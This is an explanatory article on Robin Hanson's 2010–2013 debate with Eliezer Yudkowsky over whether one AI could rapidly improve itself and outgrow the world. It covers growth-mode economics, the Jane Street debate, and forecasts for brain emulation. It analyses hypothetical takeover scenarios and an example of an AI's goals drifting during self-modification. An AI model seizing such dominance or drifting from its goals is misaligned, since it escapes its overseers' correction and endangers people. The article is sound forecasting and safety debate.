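# Robin Hanson's replies on AI risk, 2010–2013

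## The 2008 debate and what it left unsettled

Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who writes about how future technologies might change society. He trained in physics and philosophy, and worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. Between 2010 and 2013 he published a series of short replies to people who feared that a single artificial intelligence could, within days or weeks, make itself powerful enough to take over the world. Hanson thought this very unlikely. But he thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and he expected it to disrupt the world economy more than the Industrial Revolution had.

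Hanson's main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013), a research group that works on making advanced AI safe. The two shared a blog, Overcoming Bias, mostly about errors in human reasoning. They first clashed over AI there in June 2008, then argued at length through November and December, with guest posts from Carl Shulman and James Miller. According to the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* page, Yudkowsky and other contributors moved to a new site, LessWrong, in 2009, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. From then on, most of Hanson's critics answered him on LessWrong.

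MIRI later gathered the exchange into a free e-book of more than 700 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). It contains the 2008 posts with some of the authors' comments, the transcript of a live debate from 2011, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a long technical report by Yudkowsky. In a notice on the economics site Econlib, the writer agreed with Hanson that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all.

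### The vocabulary

In this debate, "foom", a sound effect, stands for one AI improving itself from weak to dominant within days or weeks. Hanson tried to state Yudkowsky's idea in a post called "AI Go Foom". In his summary, a machine can rewrite all of its own code and redesign its own hardware, which people cannot do with their brains, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. However weak it is at first, it eventually overtakes anything that grows more slowly, and if its advantage is large enough, this might take a few days. Yudkowsky replied with his own version, in which an AI's self-improvement stalls below a certain threshold of ability and takes off above it.

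Foom is the fastest and most local form of an intelligence explosion, an idea Yudkowsky credited to I. J. Good, in which smarter machines repeatedly design still smarter ones. Yudkowsky allowed some leeway on speed, writing in December 2008 that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but not unheard of.

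The 2008 debate was more about whether a takeoff would be local than about how fast it would be. A takeoff is local if one project outgrows the rest of the world, and global if many projects and the whole economy speed up together. Hanson's imaginary company UberTool is a local case. It uses its tools to build better tools, keeps the results to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The Industrial Revolution was much closer to global. Britain led for a while, but other countries copied its methods and grew rich too.

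People might build a machine mind in two ways. One is emulation, in which technicians scan a particular human brain in enough detail to record the type and position of every part of every neuron, then run computer models of those parts together. If the scan and models were good enough, the emulation (or "em") of a lawyer would talk, reason and draft contracts as that lawyer does. The other is what Hanson calls hand-coded AI, which people design directly without copying a brain.

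Any mind, however people build it, has both architecture and content. Architecture is the general design by which it thinks and learns about any topic, and content is the particular facts, skills and methods it holds. A chess player's memorised openings are content, while the capacity to learn from mistakes, which would be as useful in plumbing, is part of the architecture. Yudkowsky's model of an architectural insight was the Bayes net, a way of representing what causes what in any subject. Hanson was fond of Cyc, a database of millions of commonsense facts that its builders had been entering, mostly by hand, for more than two decades.

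Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI built so that its goals stay good for humanity as it improves itself. Suppose programmers tell a machine to make people happy, and after rewriting its own code a thousand times, it comes to count sedated people as happy. That machine is not Friendly, even if its programmers meant well. Yudkowsky held that no English instruction like this one could specify the right goals, and that testing could not guarantee that the machine had adopted them.

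### Common ground and the split

On 18 November 2008 Hanson listed what he took the two of them to agree on. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and deserved thought now. It would more likely than not arrive within a century. Both routes to it were feasible. Mathematics and deep insight could beat trend-fitting and crude analogy, while long historical trends were suggestive and no more. Some people should be working on how to make such machines friendly. (He also thought they agreed that many people say silly things on the subject.)

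Hanson and Yudkowsky differed modestly over which route would succeed first. Hanson guessed emulation, in two to six decades, and Yudkowsky guessed hand-coded AI. They differed most over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1%. The figure usually given for Yudkowsky, "over 10%", began as Hanson's guess at what Yudkowsky seemed to think, though Sotala's summary repeats it as Yudkowsky's own estimate. The list of positions that Yudkowsky drew up on 11 December includes no percentage for it.

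The dispute over numbers rested on a disagreement about method. Hanson preferred the outside view, which forecasts a case from the record of similar past cases rather than from a model of its inner workings. He wanted to use concepts that many researchers had already tested on other problems, especially those from growth economics. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works for problems that closely resemble others but fails for really new ones. For those, he argued, the best anyone can do is picture the causes at work and draw loose, qualitative conclusions. In a comment under *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* on LessWrong, Hanson protested that his answers had consisted of a lot more than projecting the next jump in growth.

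One of those answers was the case of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. Hanson thought that if any self-improving team was going to pull far ahead of the rest of the world, it would have been this one. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's self-improvement loop was too weak, since better software did not improve the brains of the people writing it. Both explanations fit this single case, so it could not settle which was right.

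Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) expressed the idea of a strong loop mathematically. Let y be an AI's ability. If something outside the AI improves it at a constant rate m, then y = m·t, a straight line. If the AI improves itself, the rate is proportional to its current ability, so dy/dt = m·y, which gives y = e^(m·t), the curve of compound interest. Yudkowsky expected a loop like this either to die out, because each improvement yields too little to produce the next, or to go "foom", with ability growing explosively. He thought anything in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

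A commenter objected that m can take any value. The same equation describes a savings account, and it can't be used to predict speed until somebody estimates m. This seems correct. The region between a fizzle and an explosion is also wider than Yudkowsky allowed. If returns diminish slightly, say dy/dt = m·y^0.9, ability ends up growing as the tenth power of time. Yudkowsky's better defence, given in the same thread, was that human timescales are a narrow band in the range of possible speeds, and there is no particular reason to expect an AI to fall within it. Another commenter, Phil, offered as a reason that humans would be improving the AI for years and that it would depend on a human economy for its parts.

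By December the two had identified the gap in the argument, but neither had the evidence to fill it. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly a matter of deep insights, so one team with the right insights could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson granted that evolution designs clumsily and must have missed good architectures. But he wrote that this did not show how much architecture matters compared with content, or how quickly anyone could find many powerful improvements to it.

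### Growth modes

Hanson based his own picture of the future on work he had done a decade earlier. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) takes estimates of total world production going back two million years (54 data points) and fits them with a series of growth modes. These are long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace, each much faster than the last. The May 2000 revision joins any two modes x and y with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where a large a makes the switch abrupt and an a near zero makes it gradual. Farming replaced foraging rather sharply (a = 2.4), while industry has been replacing farming gradually (a = 0.094).

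| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Next doubling time after another jump of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains (for comparison) | 34 million years | – | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | 2.3 weeks |

The last column is the industrial doubling time, 6.3 years or about 329 weeks, divided by the factor by which each earlier transition shortened the doubling time. The step from foraging to farming shortened it by a factor of 224,000 ÷ 909, or about 246, which gives 1.3 weeks. The step from farming to industry shortened it by a factor of 909 ÷ 6.3, or about 144, which gives 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks grows nearly seven-million-fold in a year, compared with a few percent for today's economy.

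The world economy has never doubled in as little as 6.3 years. In his 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson explained the figure by arguing that the shift from farming to industry is unfinished, with output doubling about every fifteen years and the doubling time slowly falling toward six. His 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, starts from fifteen years, applies a speedup of 60 to 250 times, and arrives at a doubling time of a week to a month. But dividing fifteen years by 60 to 250 gives about three weeks to three months, while the six-year base gives roughly a week to a month.

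Recent data also count against the six-year base. The fitted curve predicted that industry would overtake the older mode around 2020, but Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that world product doubled once between 2000 and 2019, which is slower than once every fifteen years.

The forecast's precision also depends on the choice of model. Hanson fitted a plain sum of four exponentials with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for the version he preferred. Under the plain sum, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. Most of his methods put the jump some time between 2067 and 2120, and a couple implied that it was already overdue.

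There may also be no modes. Roodman fits the record with one smoothly accelerating process, dy/dt = s·y^(1+B), where a B above zero means that a bigger economy grows at a faster rate. On a suitable chart, the farming and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from a straight line. With Roodman's preferred B of 0.55, the curve reaches infinity at a median date of 2047, which Roodman takes as a sign of instability, not a literal forecast. Hanson had tried a simpler curve of that family and found it fitted much worse, with an average error of 10%. Roodman's model adds random shocks at every step and fits a good deal better. The stepwise reading of history is therefore one defensible interpretation, and Hanson never claimed much more for it. In November 2008 he gave a 25–50% chance that the series would not continue roughly as before.

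Hanson did hold firmly that the next jump in growth would happen across the world economy rather than in one small project. In IEEE Spectrum, he argued that only a substitute for human workers could speed up the whole economy at once, because wages take about two thirds of income in rich countries, while most single industries are a small share of the economy. Emulations would be that substitute. The first might cost many billions of dollars, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Owners could add workers as fast as they could add computers, and computers were getting cheaper far faster than the economy was growing.

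None of this required one machine to get ahead of the rest. Hanson expected dozens of groups to race for the first emulation, know-how to leak between them, and the leader to be little more than a year ahead. Shulman objected that a year might be enough. A project could scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies, giving it a workforce more united than any cartel in history. Hanson doubted that copies would stay so loyal, since even twins fight, and thought that profit-seeking firms would choose whom to scan based on earning power. But he admitted that an emulation project under a rich enough Stalin was a troubling prospect. A year is a long time in an economy that doubles every few weeks, so Shulman's worry has more force than Hanson allowed.

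Hanson kept to the same division in the live debate of 2011, where he agreed that growth could become very fast on a world scale and said that the issue was how local it would be. In 2013 he turned the history of growth directly against foom. The argument ran on mainly through these pieces:

- 16–17 January 2010: "Economics of Nanotech and AI", a talk by Hanson at the Foresight 2010 conference
- June 2011: "The Betterness Explosion", a post by Hanson
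- 29 June 2011: live debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky at the trading firm Jane Street Capital
- 3 July 2011: "Debating Yudkowsky", a post by Hanson
- January 2013: "A History of Foom", a post by Hanson
- 28 January 2013: "AI-Foom Debate Summary", by Sotala
- 18 February 2013: "Foom Debate, Again", a post by Hanson
- 2013: "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", a technical report by Yudkowsky

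## Could one AI suddenly outgrow the world?

### Cities and betterness

One AI could outgrow everyone else only if something quickly improved it at almost every kind of mental work. Hanson doubted that any such thing exists, and he twice argued this by analogy. In *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010), he imagined clever people discovering a deep mathematical theory of cities. They design a city so good that everyone moves there, spend the profits on better theory and better cities, and finally buy a war machine and enslave the rest of us. The profits could be large, since one estimate valued the land around New York at $5.5 trillion in 2002. Hanson wrote that nobody worries about this because cities work well mostly by getting lots of details right. He thought minds are similar, with so many parts adapted to one another that no designer knows enough to replace the whole thing at once.

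In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), Hanson imagined someone discovering a theory of "betterness" and using it to improve their health, looks and work habits, as well as their grasp of the theory, and going on to win over investors, voters or armies. He complained that people who feared an intelligence explosion used "intelligence" to mean roughly the same thing as "betterness". He argued that an intelligent person, firm or nation has many useful mental abilities, so making it smarter means improving a wide range of them, and theories that help with a wide range are rare. He allowed one exception, that a drugged person gets better at nearly everything when the drug wears off, but this only removes a handicap. He did not rule out a grand theory of intelligence, but he wanted some sign that one exists before he took the fear very seriously.

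A commenter under the post objected that "betterness" does not refer to any mechanism. The commenter argued that a better cup of tea and a better planet have no common feature that could be increased, whereas a brain may well contain machinery that supports all intelligent behaviour. Hanson replied that a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be pretty much a theory of betterness, and was unlikely to add great power. Another commenter argued that no theory is needed, because an engineer could add a batch of neurons to a mind in software, keep the change if the mind ran mazes better, and repeat this far faster than evolution can. This second objection seems better, because Hanson had argued only against a sudden theoretical insight, and he thought most things improve through trial and error anyway.

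Yudkowsky gave his own answer eight days later at Jane Street. In the transcript, *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, he compares intelligence to a car, a machine with a design and a function, and says that nobody asks where in a car its "forwardness" is. Hanson kept using New York as his example and predicted that a city built from scratch in the desert would attract few people, even if it had better roads and subways.

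That prediction is probably right, but it does little to support Hanson's argument. People live in New York largely because other people do, which is how Hanson himself explains the high value of its land. The desert city would stay empty because nobody wants to move there first. The parts of a mind don't have to be persuaded to move, so the difficulty of starting new cities is weak evidence about how well a redesigned mind would work.

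### The Jane Street debate

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in farming and industry did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued that they would, and Hanson argued that they would not. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson counted this as a win but added that it probably reflected little on him, since contrarians usually win such debates. In the LessWrong thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, a commenter noticed that 20 of the original 85 voters had dropped out of the second count, far more than the swing between the two sides. The moderator had attributed this to people becoming undecided, and Hanson told them that they should be undecided.

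Hanson began with what earlier first movers had gained. The first humans displaced nearly all their rivals. Early farmers did about half as well, since many of their neighbours copied them or interbred with them. Edinburgh gained something by joining the Industrial Revolution early but did not take over the world. Yudkowsky thought the arrival of AI would be more like that of humans. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights into intelligence, each as big as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causality, and that one or two might put a project far ahead.

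Yudkowsky also pointed out that a laptop chip runs at two billion cycles a second and a neuron at about two hundred. A brain running a million times faster would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. Hanson answered that everyone else would have the same chips in their basements. This is a good answer, but Hanson was disputing only that one team would have the speed to itself, which is why the two kept talking past each other.

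The size of a team's lead depends on how many insights matter. If hundreds matter, one team might have thirty that its rivals lack while they have thirty that it lacks, so its net lead is small and shrinks as ideas leak out. If only one matters, whoever finds it first has the whole lead until somebody else finds or steals it. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), written four days after the event, Hanson therefore said the dispute was about how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He listed six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting big ones and answered each.

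| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's answer |
|---|---|
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others (the IQ factor) | Clever people marrying each other, or general brain chemistry, could cause this. High-IQ people need not have a different architecture |
| Human reasoning fails in many known ways | Any mind trades accuracy for speed and cost. It is unclear that these failings do much harm in real choices |
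| Humans completely dominated chimps | Humans accumulated culture, helped by language and free hands. Chimps could neither copy them nor work alongside them |
| Chimps cannot be scientists | Neither can low-IQ humans, who have the same architecture. Chimps cannot do simple jobs either, because they will not take orders |
| The invention of science sped up many fields | Science needed enough people in communication. Brains did not change |
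| Researchers aiming at general AI work on architecture and share little | They are a small minority. Most AI researchers collect small insights |

The third row matters most. Hanson's explanation is plausible, but it includes a threshold, since he says culture gives only minor benefits until it has enough support. Some modest change took our species past that point, and our relatives never caught up. Yudkowsky's argument requires only one more change like this. At Jane Street, Hanson replied by asking how many such changes are left to find, and we can't answer that from the human case.

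Hanson then gave five reasons for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare:

- Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements. Widely useful ones are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them, and intelligence covers almost everything.
- The changes that began the human, farming and industrial eras did not at once let the world support more people. They raised the rate at which that capacity grew, apparently by spreading innovations faster.
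- Older AI researchers say that new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ones.
- Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify itself, had an elegant design that Yudkowsky admired, but its growth ran out. Lenat concluded that it didn't know enough.
- Most successes in AI came when hardware got cheap enough to run old methods harder, or when people combined many small contributions, as IBM did with Watson, which had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

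The Eurisko argument is the weakest of these. Lenat acted on his own conclusion and spent many years filling the Cyc database with knowledge. Yudkowsky pointed out that Cyc had not taken off either, and that each further year without a takeoff counted against the theory. Hanson granted that Cyc might have too little content, or content in the wrong format. He may be right, but the theory is hard to refute if its defenders can always say that the system needs more content.

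The best objection in the LessWrong thread extends a concession Hanson made on stage. He had granted that a brain emulation is useless until it works, at which point it is as capable as a person. If computing were cheap by then, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies at once and might be dangerous, though he thought computing would probably still be expensive. A commenter applied this to AI in general. If AI improved gradually and in public until everyone had agents about as capable as chimps, and one group then secretly reached human level and could run its agents cheaply, everyone else's chimp-level agents would be little help against that group's.

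For one AI to suddenly outgrow the world, the last step in developing it has to be easy enough for one group to take alone, and the partial successes before it can't be of much use. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was like that, and compared it to a phone number, where dialling 90% of the digits correctly doesn't get you 90% of the person. Hanson accepted that this was true of emulations but saw no reason to think it was true of other AI, where he expected each partial success to be worth something and to sell.

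Another commenter argued that Hanson's case does not cover governments, which can start with a large share of the world's research and keep secrets better than firms. Hanson had said at Jane Street that secrecy is worthwhile in wartime, for technology with direct military uses, but that otherwise a country usually gains more by sharing. The commenter replied that the first American and Soviet nuclear tests were four years apart, and that four years would be a very long time to be the only one with human-level AI. A local takeoff could start with a large project, and Hanson's evidence about ordinary firms is less relevant to that possibility. The objection does not affect his case against an unnoticed machine in a basement.

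### Which history counts

In a June 2012 LessWrong comment, Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis", in which each person picks a different set of past events to compare AI with and refuses to consider another. Hanson preferred the farming and industrial revolutions, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred Moore's law, the steady doubling of what chips can do. Yudkowsky said he could have a real conversation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, because they would suppose that somebody did a particular thing and try to work out what would happen.

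Hanson returned to the historical record in "A History of Foom" in January 2013, and answered Yudkowsky directly the next month in "Foom Debate, Again". He denied believing in one true analogy, and treated past jumps in growth as useful but weak evidence about what causes such jumps, how often they happen and who gains. Over the last few million years, he wrote, dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone, but overall growth has sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times. He saw AIs' ability to redesign their own minds as one more such factor. It might make a difference, but most new factors have not caused a jump, so anyone who expects this one to do so needs a special reason. As in 2008, he wanted people to look for such reasons in growth economics.

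Hanson also noted that the gains had been shared more equally with each revolution. Three events make a short trend, and his explanation of it is more useful than the trend itself. Chimps could not copy humans, but neighbours could copy farmers, and whole countries could copy Britain. On this account, a takeoff is more local when rivals find it harder to copy the leader. People can study how easily rivals copy each other in AI without agreeing on which revolution AI resembles.

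Later that year, Yudkowsky (2013) gave his full answer in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked for a causal model of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability an AI gets by using the ability it already has to improve itself. He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. By analogy, self-improvement might die out (k below 1), grow steadily like today's economy (k just above 1) or explode (k well above 1). He attributed the middle view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed this.

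Yudkowsky, too, drew on economics to argue against extending past growth curves. In the 1970s the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that a known trade-off between inflation and unemployment had held only while the US Federal Reserve was restraining inflation. When the Fed stopped, employers and workers changed their expectations and the trade-off shifted. Yudkowsky argued that every historical growth curve similarly depends on human brains staying much the same, so we can't use any of these curves to predict what happens once brains improve.

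His example was chip speed. Suppose that speeds double every 18 months when humans do the research, and then run the researchers on the chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on. The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months,

after which the chips are infinitely fast.

Yudkowsky did not believe this would actually happen. It assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last, that new chips reach the researchers at once, that there are no physical limits, and that only thinking takes time. The result depends heavily on the last assumption. Suppose instead that 6 of the original 18 months go on building factories and running tests, which faster thought can't shorten. The doublings then take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, and never less than 6. Progress ends up three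 times as fast as before, which is a big change, but it never becomes infinitely fast. Yudkowsky's more modest claim, that faster engineers should beat the trend set by slower ones, still holds. But Hanson also expected a big speedup, and because chip makers sell to anyone who can pay, the example doesn't show that one project would get ahead.

To suddenly outgrow the world, one AI would have to out-think all the world's researchers combined. Yudkowsky argued that this is easier than it sounds because people don't combine their thinking well. In *New report*, the LessWrong post announcing the paper, he mentioned Garry Kasparov's chess match against "the World", which Kasparov won. A commenter replied that at the physics laboratory CERN, thousands of people may spend twenty years on a single paper that no small team could have produced. Both examples are fair. Chess allows one move at a time,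 and the thousandth adviser mostly considers moves that others have already looked at, while building a particle detector can be divided into thousands of separate jobs. Which of the two AI research resembles is an open question.

Near the end of the paper, Yudkowsky described what an extremely local takeoff would involve. AI designs would differ so much that projects could hardly trade what their systems had learned. There would be few leading projects, and they would publish little. The first AI to take off would do so because of a basic improvement to its algorithms that no other project had. This was an advance on the earlier exchanges because people can check most of these conditions before a takeoff.

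### How local AI progress has been

About fifteen years after the debate began, a LessWrong writer searched the whole e-book for predictions that events had tested, and concluded in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* that Hanson had probably done a little better, and perhaps much better, depending on how one weighs the topics. Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, which modern language models have far surpassed, but Hanson was right about most of the questions related to locality.

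In 2008 the designs presented at AI conferences varied so much that Yudkowsky could hardly imagine any two of them sharing what they knew. He thought even two AIs built on the same design would in effect write their thoughts in different languages. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in a wide variety of forms and then converge. AI did converge on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer. The reviewer points out that a better transformer now helps with speech, text and images. Engineers routinely adapt a network that someone else has trained to a new task. They can even average the internal numbers of two image generators that started from the same network and had different further training, and get a sensible blend.

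Hanson also did better on computing power. Yudkowsky expected algorithms to matter most, and guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. The reviewer dates the present era of AI to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that its makers could make far larger because they wrote it to run on graphics chips. From then until 2020, the computing power used in training runs doubled about every six months, and that growth was nearly always key to better results. This is close to Hanson's line about running old methods harder. It matters for foom because a system that needs huge amounts of hardware has to buy, build or steal it, which takes time and is hard to hide.

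Hanson's betterness argument, that there is generally no fast or easy way to improve a wide range of abilities together, fits the same record less well. If one change to one design helps with speech, text and images, then there is something fairly general to improve, and the commenter who suspected a common mechanism was closer to the truth. Hanson was right that content would matter enormously, but wrong to admire Lenat's method of having people enter it by hand. Language models pick up knowledge by training on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, which is roughly where Yudkowsky told the Jane Street audience an AI would get it.

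Yudkowsky has since written that in the 2010s AI scaled up and generalised much faster and earlier than he had described when arguing with Hanson. He thinks this shows that reality can be more extreme than he expected. He still firmly predicts a foom once an AI is well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, but he is less sure about weaker AIs.

The review's evidence is limited in two ways. First, ideas spread easily in those years partly because researchers published them, and a laboratory can stop publishing. Even an improvement as easy to copy as the transformer can't be copied until a rival learns what it is. Second, human researchers did most of the work behind the progress that the review scores, whereas foom is a claim about what happens when AI does the research. A leader whose AI is its best researcher could widen its lead with every improvement, even if each one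 leaks a few months later. That would depend on how fast improvements come compared with how fast they leak, which evidence from the years up to 2020 can't settle.

Hanson kept returning to the subject, once under the title "I Still Don't Get Foom", and he still expects the next jump in growth to leave people time to react. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later passage in which he wrote that past trends suggest a transition lasting roughly a decade, long enough for ordinary software testing to catch AIs whose goals have gone wrong. It objects that it is unclear what rule of inference leads from a handful of past transitions to that number. Hanson's own record gives the objection some support, since in 2008 he argued from the same sort of history that the next transition would take "a few years at most".

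## Would emulated brains come before other AI?

Hanson thought foom unlikely whichever kind of AI came first, but he expected people to copy a human brain into a computer before they could design an equally capable mind. If so, the first machines to match humans at most jobs would be copies of particular humans. He argued that copying a brain takes no theory of how minds work, and that people trying to design a mind directly were progressing so slowly that they would need centuries.

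### Copying without understanding

In John Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson described brain emulation as porting software with an emulator. To run an old program on a new computer, a programmer can either study and rewrite the program or write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one. An emulator runs the program unchanged, so the programmer doesn't need to know how the program works.

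An emulation project needs scans of a brain, a model of each type of brain cell and enough cheap computing to run them. Hanson wrote in a later post, *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, that the models can ignore most of what keeps a cell alive. They only have to reproduce how the cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. The simpler this is, the less detail the scans must include and the less computing the emulation needs. So he thought that whether emulations or other AI came first depended on which was easier to replace with a model, brain cells or whole brains. He expected cells to be easier, because those that handle the first stages of sight and hearing seem to do something simple.

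The writer Timothy Lee disputed this in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* (2011). He argued that engineers can treat a transistor as a logic gate, but a neuron is a complex living system, and he saw no reason to think anyone would ever reduce it to a manageable model. Hanson replied that the brain is a signal processor, and that engineers had replaced part of such a processor with the artificial ear. In *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, Lee answered that computers are easy to emulate because engineers prefer systems they can reason about, whereas natural selection doesn't favor such systems. He compared the difficulty to "NP-hard" problems, which can take so long to solve that decades of faster chips wouldn't help.

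The comparison to NP-hard problems is weak. Those problems are hard because the number of possible answers grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. A simulation works out what each part does next instead of searching through possible answers, so the computation it needs grows roughly with the number of parts. Lee's better point is that nobody knows how much of a neuron a model has to include. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) still calls this a central, unresolved question.

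The usual reply on LessWrong was that engineers rarely copy a biological system before they understand it, and that once they understand it, they build something else. Under a post about emulations, one commenter predicted that people would come to find Hanson's ems as charmingly ridiculous as flapping-wing aeroplanes. Another expected that by the time anyone could back up a mind, machines built by other means would be doing most of civilisation's thinking. The aeroplane comparison holds only if thinking, like flying, depends on a principle such as lift that a designer can use without copying the biology. Hanson doubted that thinking had such a principle, for the same reasons he doubted a theory of betterness.

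Other LessWrong commenters thought partial knowledge of the brain would be useful long before anyone knew enough to copy a person. One pointed to implants that had replaced some functions of the hippocampus and cerebellum in rats. This commenter expected the same technology to lead to emulated cats, and thought engineers would work out the cats' algorithms and build better versions.

Shulman defended taking emulation seriously, though he did not share Hanson's forecast. He told LessWrong readers that emulation probably would not come before other AI. He noted that it needs a lot of hardware and much better brain models, and that the difficulty of building those models is tied to the difficulty of AI. But he thought emulation was plausible enough this century that somebody should work out its consequences.

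### Twenty years of AI research

In August 2012 Hanson presented a paper at a conference on probability in AI, a field he had left almost twenty years earlier. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Judges rated 26.7% of its sentences true and thought 7.9% described something important in the video. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson called this pretty impressive, given how hard the problem is.

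He then asked himself how far the field had come in twenty years, as a share of the distance from where it had started to human-level ability. He guessed 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other people at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. At a steady pace, the time remaining is

20 ÷ 0.10 − 20 = 180 years, or 20 ÷ 0.05 − 20 = 380 years.

Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe a great many centuries. Over the next five years he asked experts he met elsewhere the same question and added their answers to the post. The last column of this table shows the results of his arithmetic for some of those answers.

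| Expert and field | Year asked | Progress in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, analogical reasoning | 2012 | 5% | none | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, knowledge representation | 2012 | 10% | none | 180 |
| Wendy Hall, computer-assisted training | 2013 | under 1% | not given | over 1,980 |
| Claire Cardie, language processing | 2013 | 20% | not given | 80 |
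| Boi Faltings, constraint satisfaction | 2013 | past human level 20 years ago | not given | 0 |
| Aaron Dollar, robotic grasping | 2014 | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz, language | 2016 | 10% | faster in the last five years | 180 |

These estimates come from about fifteen people Hanson happened to meet, and none of them had a unit for measuring progress. It isn't clear what 5% of the way to human analogical reasoning would look like, or whether two experts who both answered 5% meant the same thing. Hanson sensibly asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because anyone looking back can define a field around whatever succeeded. But a new method that cut across the old fields was about to arrive, and a question framed this way was likely to miss it.

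The assumption of a steady pace matters even more. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, but covers twice as much in each decade as in the one before. Then it covered about 1.7% in the first decade and 3.3% in the second, and will cover 6.7%, 13%, 27% and 53% in the next four. It would finish in just under 40 more years, instead of the 380 it would need at a steady pace. Most of the people Hanson asked first had noticed no acceleration, which gave him some reason to assume a steady pace, but several of those he asked from 2014 on had noticed acceleration.

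In a 2013 LessWrong thread, Shulman cited the estimate as one of his reasons for expecting human-level AI near the end of the century, though he added that nobody had tried it on the fields making the most progress. Yudkowsky replied that he was surprised to hear such a late date from someone he respected, and that he would expect even uploads (another name for emulations) before 2100.

A larger survey later produced a very different estimate. In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI), AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence about the future of AI, applied Hanson's arithmetic to both sets of responses. Hanson's experts gave a median of 372 years from 2020, which follows from a 5% answer in 2012 (400 − 20 − 8). The group's own 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, with 107 usable answers, gave 36 years.

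Hanson suggested that the gap might come from his asking only people with at least twenty years in their field. This explains part of it. In the 2016 survey, the eight people with that much experience gave a median of 142 years, while the 69 with less than ten years gave a median of 24. AI Impacts suggested that either most of the progress was recent or newcomers overrate what they have seen. If progress was speeding up, as 67% of the 2016 respondents thought, newcomers had seen mostly the fast years, while veterans were averaging these with the slow ones. That would make the veterans' answers a worse guide to the future, despite their longer experience.

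Hanson also never asked neuroscientists the same question about modelling brain cells, and he noted in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* that nobody had surveyed them about emulation. He was comparing an outside view of AI, based on its past rate of progress, with an inside view of emulation, based on what its parts seemed to require, so AI was bound to look slow by comparison.

### Which technology comes last

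Hanson argued in late 2009, in *Bad Emulation Advance*, that the consequences of emulation depend on which of the three technologies is ready last. He wrote it after IBM announced a simulation with a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, more than a cat's brain has. The simulation ran on a supercomputer that drew 1.4 megawatts, and took 500 seconds to simulate five seconds of activity.

Hanson preferred computing to be the last technology needed for emulation to arrive. The first emulations would then be very expensive, and would take over jobs slowly as computing got cheaper. If one cost $1 billion a year to run at first and the price halved every two years, it would take 28 years to fall to about $60,000, and everyone could see the change coming. Many competing firms sell computers, so one group would also have difficulty keeping the technology to itself.

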